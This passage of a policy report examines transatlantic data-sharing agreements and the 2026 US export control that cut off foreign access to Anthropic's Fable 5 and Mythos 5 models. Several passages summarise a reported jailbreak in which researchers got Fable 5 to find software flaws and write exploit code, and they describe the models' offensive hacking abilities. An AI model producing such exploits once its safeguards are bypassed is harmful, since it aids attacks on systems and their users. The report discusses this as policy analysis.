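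The Commission sent DHS a questionnaire, and its team spent two days at DHS offices in September 2019, including the centre that screens passengers. The team included data protection and police experts from member states. They spoke to analysts who used the records, and they received documents on privacy controls and the targeting rules, which compare bookings with patterns of known criminal activity. Some of the information was classified. DHS could comment on a draft of the findings and identify material that should not be published.

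This produced facts that outsiders could hardly have found themselves. The records were open to 16,233 DHS employees in August 2019, and the number had risen steadily since 2013. DHS had disclosed records to other American authorities 12,189 times since 2012, but only 242 of these disclosures went to state or local agencies. It had sent 70 records of EU residents to 19 countries, eight of them in the EU. The team also learned that local targeting rules were checked less rigorously than national ones. DHS tested national rules on past data and reviewed them every quarter, but it had no specific requirement for feedback on the effects of rules in use.

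The team found that DHS complied on many points, but recommended fewer users, better checks on sharing and immediate deletion of sensitive data. DHS rejected immediate deletion, arguing that the agreement did not require it and that DHS had never used sensitive data except to test the filters.

Oversight within the United States was weaker than the agreement seemed to promise. DHS's privacy office had carried out five internal reviews, but the inspector general, Congress and its audit office had carried out none since the signing. American officials suggested this was because DHS complied and the public had not complained. Between June 2015 and June 2019, DHS's redress programme received only three European inquiries that mentioned passenger records. But few passengers would know whether an official had used their booking, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. This is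 a good argument for the individual notices that the court required of Canada.

The hardest disagreement was over keeping old records. American officials said that Opinion 1/15 had no direct legal effect on their agreement, and that the court had not seen the evidence for keeping the data. They said old bookings had identified two men who travelled to Pakistan with the main suspect in a plot to bomb the New York subway. DHS would have lost that lead if it had deleted the records after the men left the United States.

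Such cases show that old records are sometimes valuable, so DHS would lose useful information if the court's rule removed them. But DHS chose the examples, and it is unclear whether the subway plotters' bookings came under the EU agreement at all. Almost 80 percent of the records that DHS shared with other American agencies were no more than a year old, but that figure leaves out DHS's own searches, so it doesn't settle how useful older records are either. The European team asked DHS to keep reviewing whether it needed the dormant database.

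The team also listed seven ways the agreement fell short of Opinion 1/15, including retention, sensitive data, notice and independent oversight. The European Commission's report to Parliament and the Council, *Joint evaluation of the Agreement with the USA* (2021), promised only to consider what to do next. The Atlantic Council's *Avoiding the Next Transatlantic Security Crisis* (2021) warned of a coming clash and urged senior American officials to reopen the subject with Europe. The clash did not come, and the Commission's public list shows no review of the American agreement after 2019. Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* notes that neither the American agreement nor a similar Australian one has changed.

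The agreement almost certainly renewed itself on 1 July 2026. Under Article 26, it renews for another seven years unless one side gives at least twelve months' notice, and neither the EU nor the United States has announced giving notice. The renewed agreement would last until mid-2033, although either side can end it earlier with 120 days' notice. Automatic renewal protects both sides from a sudden gap. It also lets European governments keep an agreement that their own reviewers found deficient without voting for it again.

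Joint review thus worked fairly well for learning facts but poorly for changing terms. The reviewers could make recommendations, but only the EU as a whole could suspend the agreement, and it never came close to doing so. An AI agreement that relied on joint review would have the same weakness unless certain findings automatically triggered a consequence, such as a pause in sharing.

### Do courts and parliaments strengthen the weaker side?

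In principle, a court can help its own government by ruling out bad deals. In the earlier bargaining example, the stronger side got 70 of the 100 units and the ally got 30. Suppose the ally's court forbids any agreement worth less than 40 to the ally. The stronger side can then get at most 60, which is still more than its fallback of 50, so it should agree. If the minimum is 55, the stronger side can get at most 45 and will refuse, leaving the ally with its fallback of 10. The ruling helps only if the other side still gets more than its fallback and believes that the exchange will otherwise stop.

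The court's opinion on the Canada agreement probably improved its terms. Canada accepted safeguards that were missing from the 2014 draft and that the European negotiators had no authority to give up. But Canada's privacy law was already fairly close to Europe's, so these concessions may have been easier for Canada than they would have been for the United States. The opinion also shaped the EU's later agreement with Britain. Britain accepted a similar rule on deleting records after passengers depart, but got extra time to adapt its systems.

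American negotiators had little reason to fear that Europe would stop the exchange when a deadline passed, because European institutions had repeatedly let it continue. The Commission tolerated transfers in 2003 before any agreement existed. The court allowed a grace period in 2006, Parliament postponed its vote in 2010 when it could have refused consent, and the Commission left the American agreement in place after 2017. Each decision was reasonable, since a sudden stop would have hurt airlines and travellers. The negotiators also had the backing of Congress, which had made collection of the data compulsory.

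Parliament's power to refuse consent still seems to have mattered in 2012. The masking rule and the tighter definition of crimes came after Parliament demanded new terms, and the governments had accepted weaker terms when they negotiated without it. But the 2007 agreement was due to expire in 2014, so the governments would have had to renegotiate anyway, and it is impossible to know how much they would have obtained without Parliament's demands.

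The delay mostly benefited the United States, which kept receiving data while Europeans argued. During those years passenger screening also became normal elsewhere. The EU adopted its own system in 2016. Rosenzweig, a former DHS official who had spent more than two years arguing with Europeans about the American system, called the irony "rather deep" when they were planning their own. In December 2017, five months after the court's opinion, the UN Security Council required all member states to develop the ability to collect passenger records. American officials could then cite worldwide practice as a reason to read the opinion narrowly.

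Delays in an agreement on AI models would usually hurt the ally. A European court could stop companies from sending incident data to the United States, which would give European negotiators something to bargain with. But it could not order the US government to license a model for Europe. If judges struck down an access agreement and negotiations took as long as they did with Canada, European users could spend years without the best models.

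## When a private company holds what governments want

Airlines caught between American and European law had few options, because they could not serve the United States without landing there. A company that only stores or carries data, by contrast, can move the data to another country, redesign a product so that the company cannot read what customers store in it, or stop selling the product. AI developers have similar options. By using these options, companies have affected agreements between governments on bank transfers and on the emails and files that people keep online.

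### Bank transfers and the move to Switzerland

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment messages between banks around the world. A typical message gives the amount and the names and account numbers of the payer and recipient. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept one copy of its messages in the Netherlands and another in Virginia. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on the Virginia centre. The subpoenas covered whole categories of messages, which the Treasury then searched for people it suspected of financing terrorism. SWIFT complied but grew uneasy and negotiated limits. An outside auditor would check the programme, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop any that looked improper.

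American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006, and Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. SWIFT then built a data centre in Switzerland and, from the start of 2010, stopped copying intra-European messages to Virginia. American subpoenas could no longer reach those messages, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU. The move greatly strengthened Europe's bargaining position.

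EU governments almost gave up that advantage. They signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before Parliament gained its power of consent. Parliament rejected it on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Passenger records had kept flowing during the disputes over them, but this time the messages stored in Europe stayed there until a new agreement took effect on 1 August, so American negotiators had a good reason to make concessions quickly.

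Parliament agreed only on the condition that Europol, the EU's police agency, could block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*. The Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, which checks that the request specifies the categories of data, explains why the Treasury needs them, and is as narrow as possible. SWIFT can send the messages only after Europol approves. Treasury analysts may then search them only for people with a suspected link to terrorism. An official appointed by the European Commission monitors these searches in Washington, alongside SWIFT's own overseers, and can question or block a search.

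Europol's check was weak at first. It had approved every request by March 2011, when its data protection inspectors reported that the early requests were nearly identical and too abstract to verify. American officials had explained some of them orally, so the inspectors had no record of those explanations to examine.

Later reviews were more favourable. In 2019 a joint team spent one day at Europol and two at the Treasury to review 35 months of activity, and the Commission was satisfied, according to a European Parliament summary. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that in 2022 the Commission was again "broadly satisfied" and found that Europol was doing its checks properly. But the Commission relied on information from the Treasury and Europol, the two bodies under review. Europol also has an interest in approving requests,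 because European police benefit from the searches. The searches produced more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021, though that figure does not show how many leads solved or prevented a crime.

The official in Washington is probably a better safeguard than Europol, which has to judge a bulk request before anyone knows which searches will follow. The official can see individual searches and the reasons for them. Neither can see what American agencies collect outside the agreement.

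That limitation became important in 2013, when press reports based on Snowden's documents alleged that the NSA had tapped SWIFT's network directly. On 23 October, Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension. The vote was not binding; Parliament could withhold its consent before the agreement began but had no comparable power afterwards. The Commission consulted the Treasury, accepted its written assurances, and announced a month later that it had found no breach. The agreement stayed in force and has renewed automatically every year since 2015.

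### A British request to an American company

The SWIFT agreement covers bulk data. CLOUD Act agreements let investigators ask a company for one person's data without first getting an American official's approval. Because American services are popular abroad, a suspect in Leeds may well use an American email provider, but US law generally forbids the company to give the contents of messages to a foreign government. British police used to send their requests to the US Justice Department, which took them to an American court. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* describes how such requests overwhelmed the office that handled them. By 2013 the average wait was about ten months. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022, and the only other one is with Australia.

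Suppose the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, suspects a man in Liverpool of importing cocaine and wants to read his emails as they arrive. The agency first needs a British warrant, which a minister must sign and an independent judicial commissioner must approve. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must also identify a specific person, account or device, which rules out bulk collection (Covington, *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement*, 2019).

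The agency must then check who the suspect is. It may not target anyone in the United States, or American citizens and permanent residents anywhere. Under the definitions that the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) sent to Congress, it may not target American corporations either. Britain got narrower protection, mainly for people and companies located in Britain. Under the agreement, a Briton living in Spain therefore lacks the protection from American requests that an American there has from British ones.

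A unit in the Home Office checks the order, certifies that it complies with the agreement, and sends it to the company. The order's legal force comes only from British law, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice. American law no longer forbids the company to comply. If the company's lawyers think the order falls outside the agreement, they can take their objection to the Home Office and then to the Justice Department, which can rule that the agreement does not apply. Otherwise the company sends the emails directly to Britain.

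Britain cannot pass the emails to another country without American consent, a restriction similar to the third-party rule in intelligence sharing. Britain also needs American permission to use the data in a case that raises free-speech concerns, and the United States needs British permission to use data in a death-penalty case.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects the agencies that make these requests. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes high compliance, with 14 breaches of the agreement by the intelligence agencies that year. It also describes a dispute with MI5, the domestic security service. IPCO thought MI5 took too little account of the fact that some American companies hold only contact lists while others return years of messages. MI5 disagreed about what the agreement required. IPCO then used its statutory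 powers to make every agency state how far back it wanted stored data to go. The European teams that reviewed passenger records could only recommend changes like this.

### Why the host state can be generous

By October 2024 Britain had made 20,142 requests to American companies, and the United States had made 63 to British ones, according to a Justice Department report to Congress summarised in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025). All but 37 of the British requests used the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly for live interception. All but one of the American requests were for stored data.

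The imbalance was predictable because few British companies have customers around the world, and most of those that could receive a request are phone companies with mainly British users, whom American investigators generally cannot target. Britain credits the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and identifying 41 threats to life in the first half of 2024. The report does not give the share of requests that produced useful information.

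The United States gives up fairly little by allowing this, because the companies do the work and foreign governments may not target Americans. The *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* (2025) argues that lifting the legal block is "not necessarily an altruistic concession", because it can help American companies stay competitive and trusted abroad. Congress also hoped that countries with easier access to data would have less reason to pass surveillance laws aimed at American companies.

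The United States can be generous partly because it keeps control of the legal block. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*, the Attorney General must make four certifications to Congress before an agreement takes effect. They cover the other country's protections for privacy and civil liberties, its procedures for limiting what it collects about Americans, the limits on its orders, and encryption. The agreement itself must not require companies to be able to decrypt data. Congress then has 180 days to pass a resolution to stop the agreement. The Justice Department must review its findings every five years, and it last renewed them for Britain in November 2024. Either government can end the agreement on one month's notice.

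If the agreement ended, Britain would lose about 9,900 requests a year and the United States about 31, at the 2022–24 rate. Almost none of the British requests could have gone through the fallback, an older treaty route that cannot be used for live interception.

### The order to Apple

Britain has some leverage of its own, because American companies do business there. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data when it receives a warrant. The Home Office gave Apple one in January 2025, and the dispute that followed centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups on users' devices so Apple cannot read the backups.

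The order covered Apple's users worldwide, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British internet policy think tank. Computer Weekly reported that the order reached all iCloud data, not only backups with the extra protection, though the court document it cited was based on "assumed facts". In February Apple stopped offering the extra protection to new users in Britain, then challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

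Britain's order would keep the data readable, and the CLOUD Act agreement would let Apple send it to British investigators. American politicians therefore challenged the agreement. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the Attorney General to re-examine the finding that British law adequately protected privacy, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, called the demand an "egregious" violation of Americans' rights and ordered a legal review.

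It was not clear that Britain had broken the agreement, because the encryption certification covers the agreement's terms and the order rested on a separate British law. A few months earlier, the Justice Department had concluded that recent changes to British surveillance law did "not directly implicate" the CLOUD Act's criteria. But the United States could leave the agreement on a month's notice without showing a breach.

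Britain soon made a partial concession. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quote a July 2025 Financial Times report in which a British official said the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down" because the matter had annoyed the US vice-president. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. It is hard to say how much the agreement influenced that decision, because no public document shows the United States threatening to end it and Britain wanted American goodwill on many other issues.

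The concession was also narrow. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new order that the Home Office issued in September 2025, this time limited to users in Britain. British officials told the Financial Times that the Americans were no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. American pressure had protected Americans' data, but Apple's British customers still could not turn the feature on.

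Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice, but it did not publish the contents or decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new users in Britain still could not turn on the feature, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

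Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the order interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson's reply that Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". IPCO objects to the word "backdoor" because investigators would still need separate authorisation to obtain any data. That is a fair answer to the fear of unlimited government access, but it doesn't address the security objection that if Apple holds the keys, someone else may be able to steal them.

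### What companies do for themselves

Companies have often protected their customers in these disputes, but mainly when it suited them. Apple advertises privacy, and SWIFT needed to keep the confidence of European banks. British phone companies had little to gain from helping American police. Some were reluctant to answer American requests even though the agreement permits it, because their lawyers feared liability under British data protection law. The Justice Department complained that the British government had done too little to reassure the companies. A government's permission may therefore achieve little until a company's lawyers are sure it is safe to comply.

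Secrecy makes it harder for companies to get help from their own government. A company that receives a British notice may not reveal it without permission. According to a letter from two members of Congress that the tribunal quotes, Britain let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the vice-president and their staff, but not Congress. Another company had told the Justice Department that the secrecy rules limited what it could report about British practices.

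Salgado proposes letting companies notify American officials of such orders and barring each country from imposing its surveillance laws on the other's companies. Salgado spent 13 years as Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and the second proposal would suit companies very well. Britain would probably refuse it, because Britain would lose much of its power over services its citizens use every day. The right to notify seems easier to accept and would at least involve both governments earlier in a dispute.

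AI developers could face similar conflicts. Britain might order a developer to hand over its logs of a cyberattack while an American export-control order limits what it can send abroad. An agreement modelled on the CLOUD Act would remove only the American legal obstacle. If Britain then used its own laws to demand too much, the developer could withdraw its model from Britain, as Apple did with its encryption feature.

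## Who decides which allies can use frontier models

Apple itself decided to withdraw its encryption feature from Britain, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide because the US government had ordered it to keep them from foreigners. The government lifted the order after 18 days. The order is the clearest case so far of one government deciding whether people in allied countries may use a frontier model. Allied governments had no formal part in imposing or lifting it.

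### Who chose the first users

Until then Anthropic had mostly chosen the users of its riskiest models itself. In April it gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

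Anthropic picked organisations by how much harm an attack on them could do. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wanted to give defenders a head start, since it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The US government already had some influence over the list, because Anthropic had worked with it for several weeks before the expansion.

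The same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the government a larger role. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

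All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for new models. It doesn't mention allied governments, which leaves open whether they can be among the trusted partners.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed most requests about hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos had needed 31 minutes in recent testing to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

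Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied equally to Britain and Russia, and it covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

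In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an unnamed official said the administration acted because another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" the model (bypass its safeguards) and because it had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

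Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

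Lawyers also doubted that answering a customer's question is an export, because the customer never receives the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks that power now.

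Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but under the export rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

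An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left a judge little reason to rule on whether the department had the power to impose it, but Commerce did not give up its claim to that power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reported. Companies are therefore much less free to opt out than the executive order suggests.

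Kessler also said the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed say in a decision that cut off every ally at once. Four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

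### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

Suppose a Finnish power company wants to use Mythos 5 to check the software that controls its grid. Under the June rules, American officials would first classify the model. Commerce normally classifies an item by putting it in a numbered category on a public list, which had no category for AI models. The Biden administration had planned one for model weights, in a rule that also set country-by-country limits on chip exports, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Lutnick's letter instead named two models and one company, so Finland could not look up its own position as it could have on a public list.

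Next, Anthropic must apply for a licence, because it is the exporter. The Finnish company can only ask it to apply. The Finnish government can lobby in Washington but has no formal role.

The power company must also be on a customer list. Anthropic has its own security requirements, and from late June the government had a separate list of approved organisations. Either one could prevent the Finnish company from getting access.

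Anthropic then has to check who is using the model, and this step failed on 12 June. Anthropic knew its customers' accounts and payment details, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Under the rules, a German engineer in Seattle is a foreign person if they have a work visa but not if they have permanent residence. An American working in Helsinki is not a foreign person, but the letter still covered their access because it applied to every destination outside the United States.

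Many users reach Anthropic's models without logging in to its service, for example through a sales tool or coding program that a business has built on a model. The software sends requests automatically on behalf of whoever is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections, because a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly. Anthropic would have needed thousands of business customers to trace their connections before it could be confident of complying.

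Even an accurate check would not have guaranteed compliance. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign persons hold 50,000 of a provider's million American accounts. A check that catches 98 percent of them would still let 1,000 through, and each could put the provider in breach. If the check also wrongly rejected 1 percent of the other account holders, it would shut out 9,500 people entitled to use the model. The letter allowed no margin for error and no time to build a check, and it threatened financial and civil penalties, so only a complete shutdown was certain to comply.

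Revoking access, the last step, takes a few hours. Anthropic disabled both models on the night it received the letter. By comparison, the United States must give 120 days' notice to end its agreement with the EU on passenger records and a month's notice to end its CLOUD Act agreement with Britain. A customer of a hosted model has no guarantee of such notice unless its government has negotiated one.

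### How access came back

Access came back through private talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 institutions qualified, including many of the largest American companies, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*. Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month.

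The exemption solved the identity problem by approving organisations instead of people. Anthropic only had to know that a request came from an approved organisation, such as a bank, and the bank's German engineers could work as before. The exemption did not help the Finnish power company, because Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

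| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The general public | Anthropic's own terms |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Licence for any foreign person or destination |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved institutions | No customers | Exemption for listed organisations and their staff |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others waiting | The general public | No licence, but Anthropic "coordinates" wider Mythos access with the government |

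In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic made these promises only to the US government, although foreign users had also lost access to Fable 5.

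The last row of the table matters most for allies. Anthropic was still working with the government on when its international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, even though the licence requirement had gone. An ally can read a licence rule and a customer can challenge it in court, but an understanding between a company and its government is much harder to contest because there may be no published decision.

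OpenAI's customers were in a similar position, even without an export control. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared the partners' details with officials. By mid-July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration as dictating which companies received new models from both developers.

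### The case for restriction

Much of the American security case starts from facts that Anthropic accepts. Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Anthropic also concedes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of Fable's hacking abilities.

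If so, a public release gives hostile intelligence services a chance to look for that jailbreak. Officials worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia, and a provider that cannot verify nationality can hardly identify an intelligence officer using a front company in an allied country. A few weeks' delay lets defenders repair the most important systems first. Amazon's researchers found their bypass almost immediately after the release, so an official could reasonably have feared that someone would soon find a more serious one.

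The evidence for acting on this jailbreak was much weaker. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Barring foreigners from Fable 5 would therefore have denied them very little of what the jailbreak made possible.

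Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it used, so others could repeat the comparison. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, which Kessler credited with assessing such risks for the department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Officials may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but they have not described any in public.

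Timing may be the better defence of the order. Officials wanted to protect government systems before a powerful model spread, and export control was their only quick legal tool. But a short pause for every user, or a ban limited to a few countries, would have fit that aim better than a rule about foreigners.

### The case for allied access

Allies objected partly because they depend on models that another government can switch off. Newsday (2026) reported that the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration had made Europeans more suspicious of America's control over AI. A manager at the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of relying on models that a provider can withdraw from the global market after launch. Security firms sell alternatives to some of these services, but allied governments had developed the same concern independently.

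The other objection is that the ban weakened a shared defence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban excluded international partners' cyber defenders as well as possible attackers. French officials saw a danger in denying allies these models just when governments needed stronger tools to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

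The cost of a delay depends on how soon attackers will have something similar:

share of the head start lost = extra months an ally waits ÷ months until attackers have a comparable model

If attackers need 6 to 12 months, in line with Anthropic's estimate for rival developers, an ally that waits two months longer than American companies loses between a sixth and a third of its time to prepare. (Whether restriction also slows the attackers is a separate question.)

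Allies still get some benefit from a model that only Americans can use. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, it can send the fix to Finnish users as well as American ones. But American companies are unlikely to check the software that a Finnish utility wrote for its own grid. The case for giving allies access is therefore strongest for software they write or maintain themselves, and for the services that depend on it.

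The June ban was also less complete than it first appeared. Anthropic left its other models available, apparently including Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had used since April. The EU already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Allied defenders mainly lost access to the newest model for several weeks, and some lost it for longer. The ban probably did more harm by making them less confident that they would get the next model.

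### Talks at Evian and Ankara

The ban was three days old when the G7 leaders began their summit of 15 to 17 June in Evian, France. Representatives of several countries raised the problem with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, The Jerusalem Post reported. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, and one diplomat said these could be countries or companies. President Emmanuel Macron then met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The G7 Research Group notes that this was the first G7 summit at which the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for a working session.

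Leaders at the Evian summit pledged closer coordination on frontier AI, and Macron expected wider access to follow, according to Euronext's *Macron says he expects progress broadening access*. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) describes the AI companies' apparent support for fair access as a welcome result for the other G7 members. But the summit did not address how American and Chinese models are used in other countries' jurisdictions, and a White House official promised only "an open line of communication".

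The diplomats left open whether "trusted partner" would mean a country or a company. If Washington trusted Finland as a country, every qualifying Finnish organisation could expect access, and the Finnish government could help decide which ones qualified. If it trusted companies one by one, it could admit a Finnish bank and refuse a Finnish ministry without ever negotiating with the Finnish government. In his letter nine days after the summit, Lutnick used "trusted partner" to mean the organisations on his own list.

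NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the ban ended. Before the summit, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and she expected them to talk informally at the summit. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, did not plan to send anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models.

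A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". Many allies would have done so if they had been given access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they move first. They can do that only if they are given the models in time.

In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the EU and several of its members gave Washington something it wanted by joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI and critical minerals. Axios also reports that an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange regular talks on technology, including frontier models. Europe benefits from secure supply chains too, so joining was not simply a concession. But European governments do not appear to have made access to models a condition of joining, and they would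 have had more leverage before signing than after.

The EU has also refused to trade its AI rules for access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The United Arab Emirates, which has fewer AI rules, asked to help design the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

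### What allies could use by the autumn

By early August the administration had completed the voluntary framework the June order called for but did not plan to publish it. It briefed only a handful of companies and kept the thresholds for covered models and the list of trusted partners secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government qualified. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

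An ally might therefore hold a written assurance that neither side has made public, much as the UKUSA agreement stayed secret for decades. Keeping the threshold secret is reasonable, since adversaries would learn from a published one which abilities worry the NSA. Keeping the membership rules secret is harder to justify, because an ally that doesn't know what makes a partner trusted can't work towards becoming one, and its companies can't judge how long they might have to wait.

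An ally may need both the developer and the US government to agree before it can use a frontier model. Digital Today reports that Anthropic told the EU it needed government approval to provide Mythos, and that EU officials then expanded their talks with the US administration. Even a willing government was not always enough to get an ally early access, since Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AISI. Some British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

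Anthropic has also shared some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without sharing the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 21 August, describes a separate security product that lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. The UKUSA agreement made a similar distinction between products and methods.

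This would meet much of the Finnish power company's need, but the company would have to let an American provider's system read the code that runs its grid. A defence ministry might refuse to do that with its own software. Direct access to Mythos through Glasswing was still growing "in collaboration with" the US government, and operators of critical infrastructure had priority if they met strict security controls.

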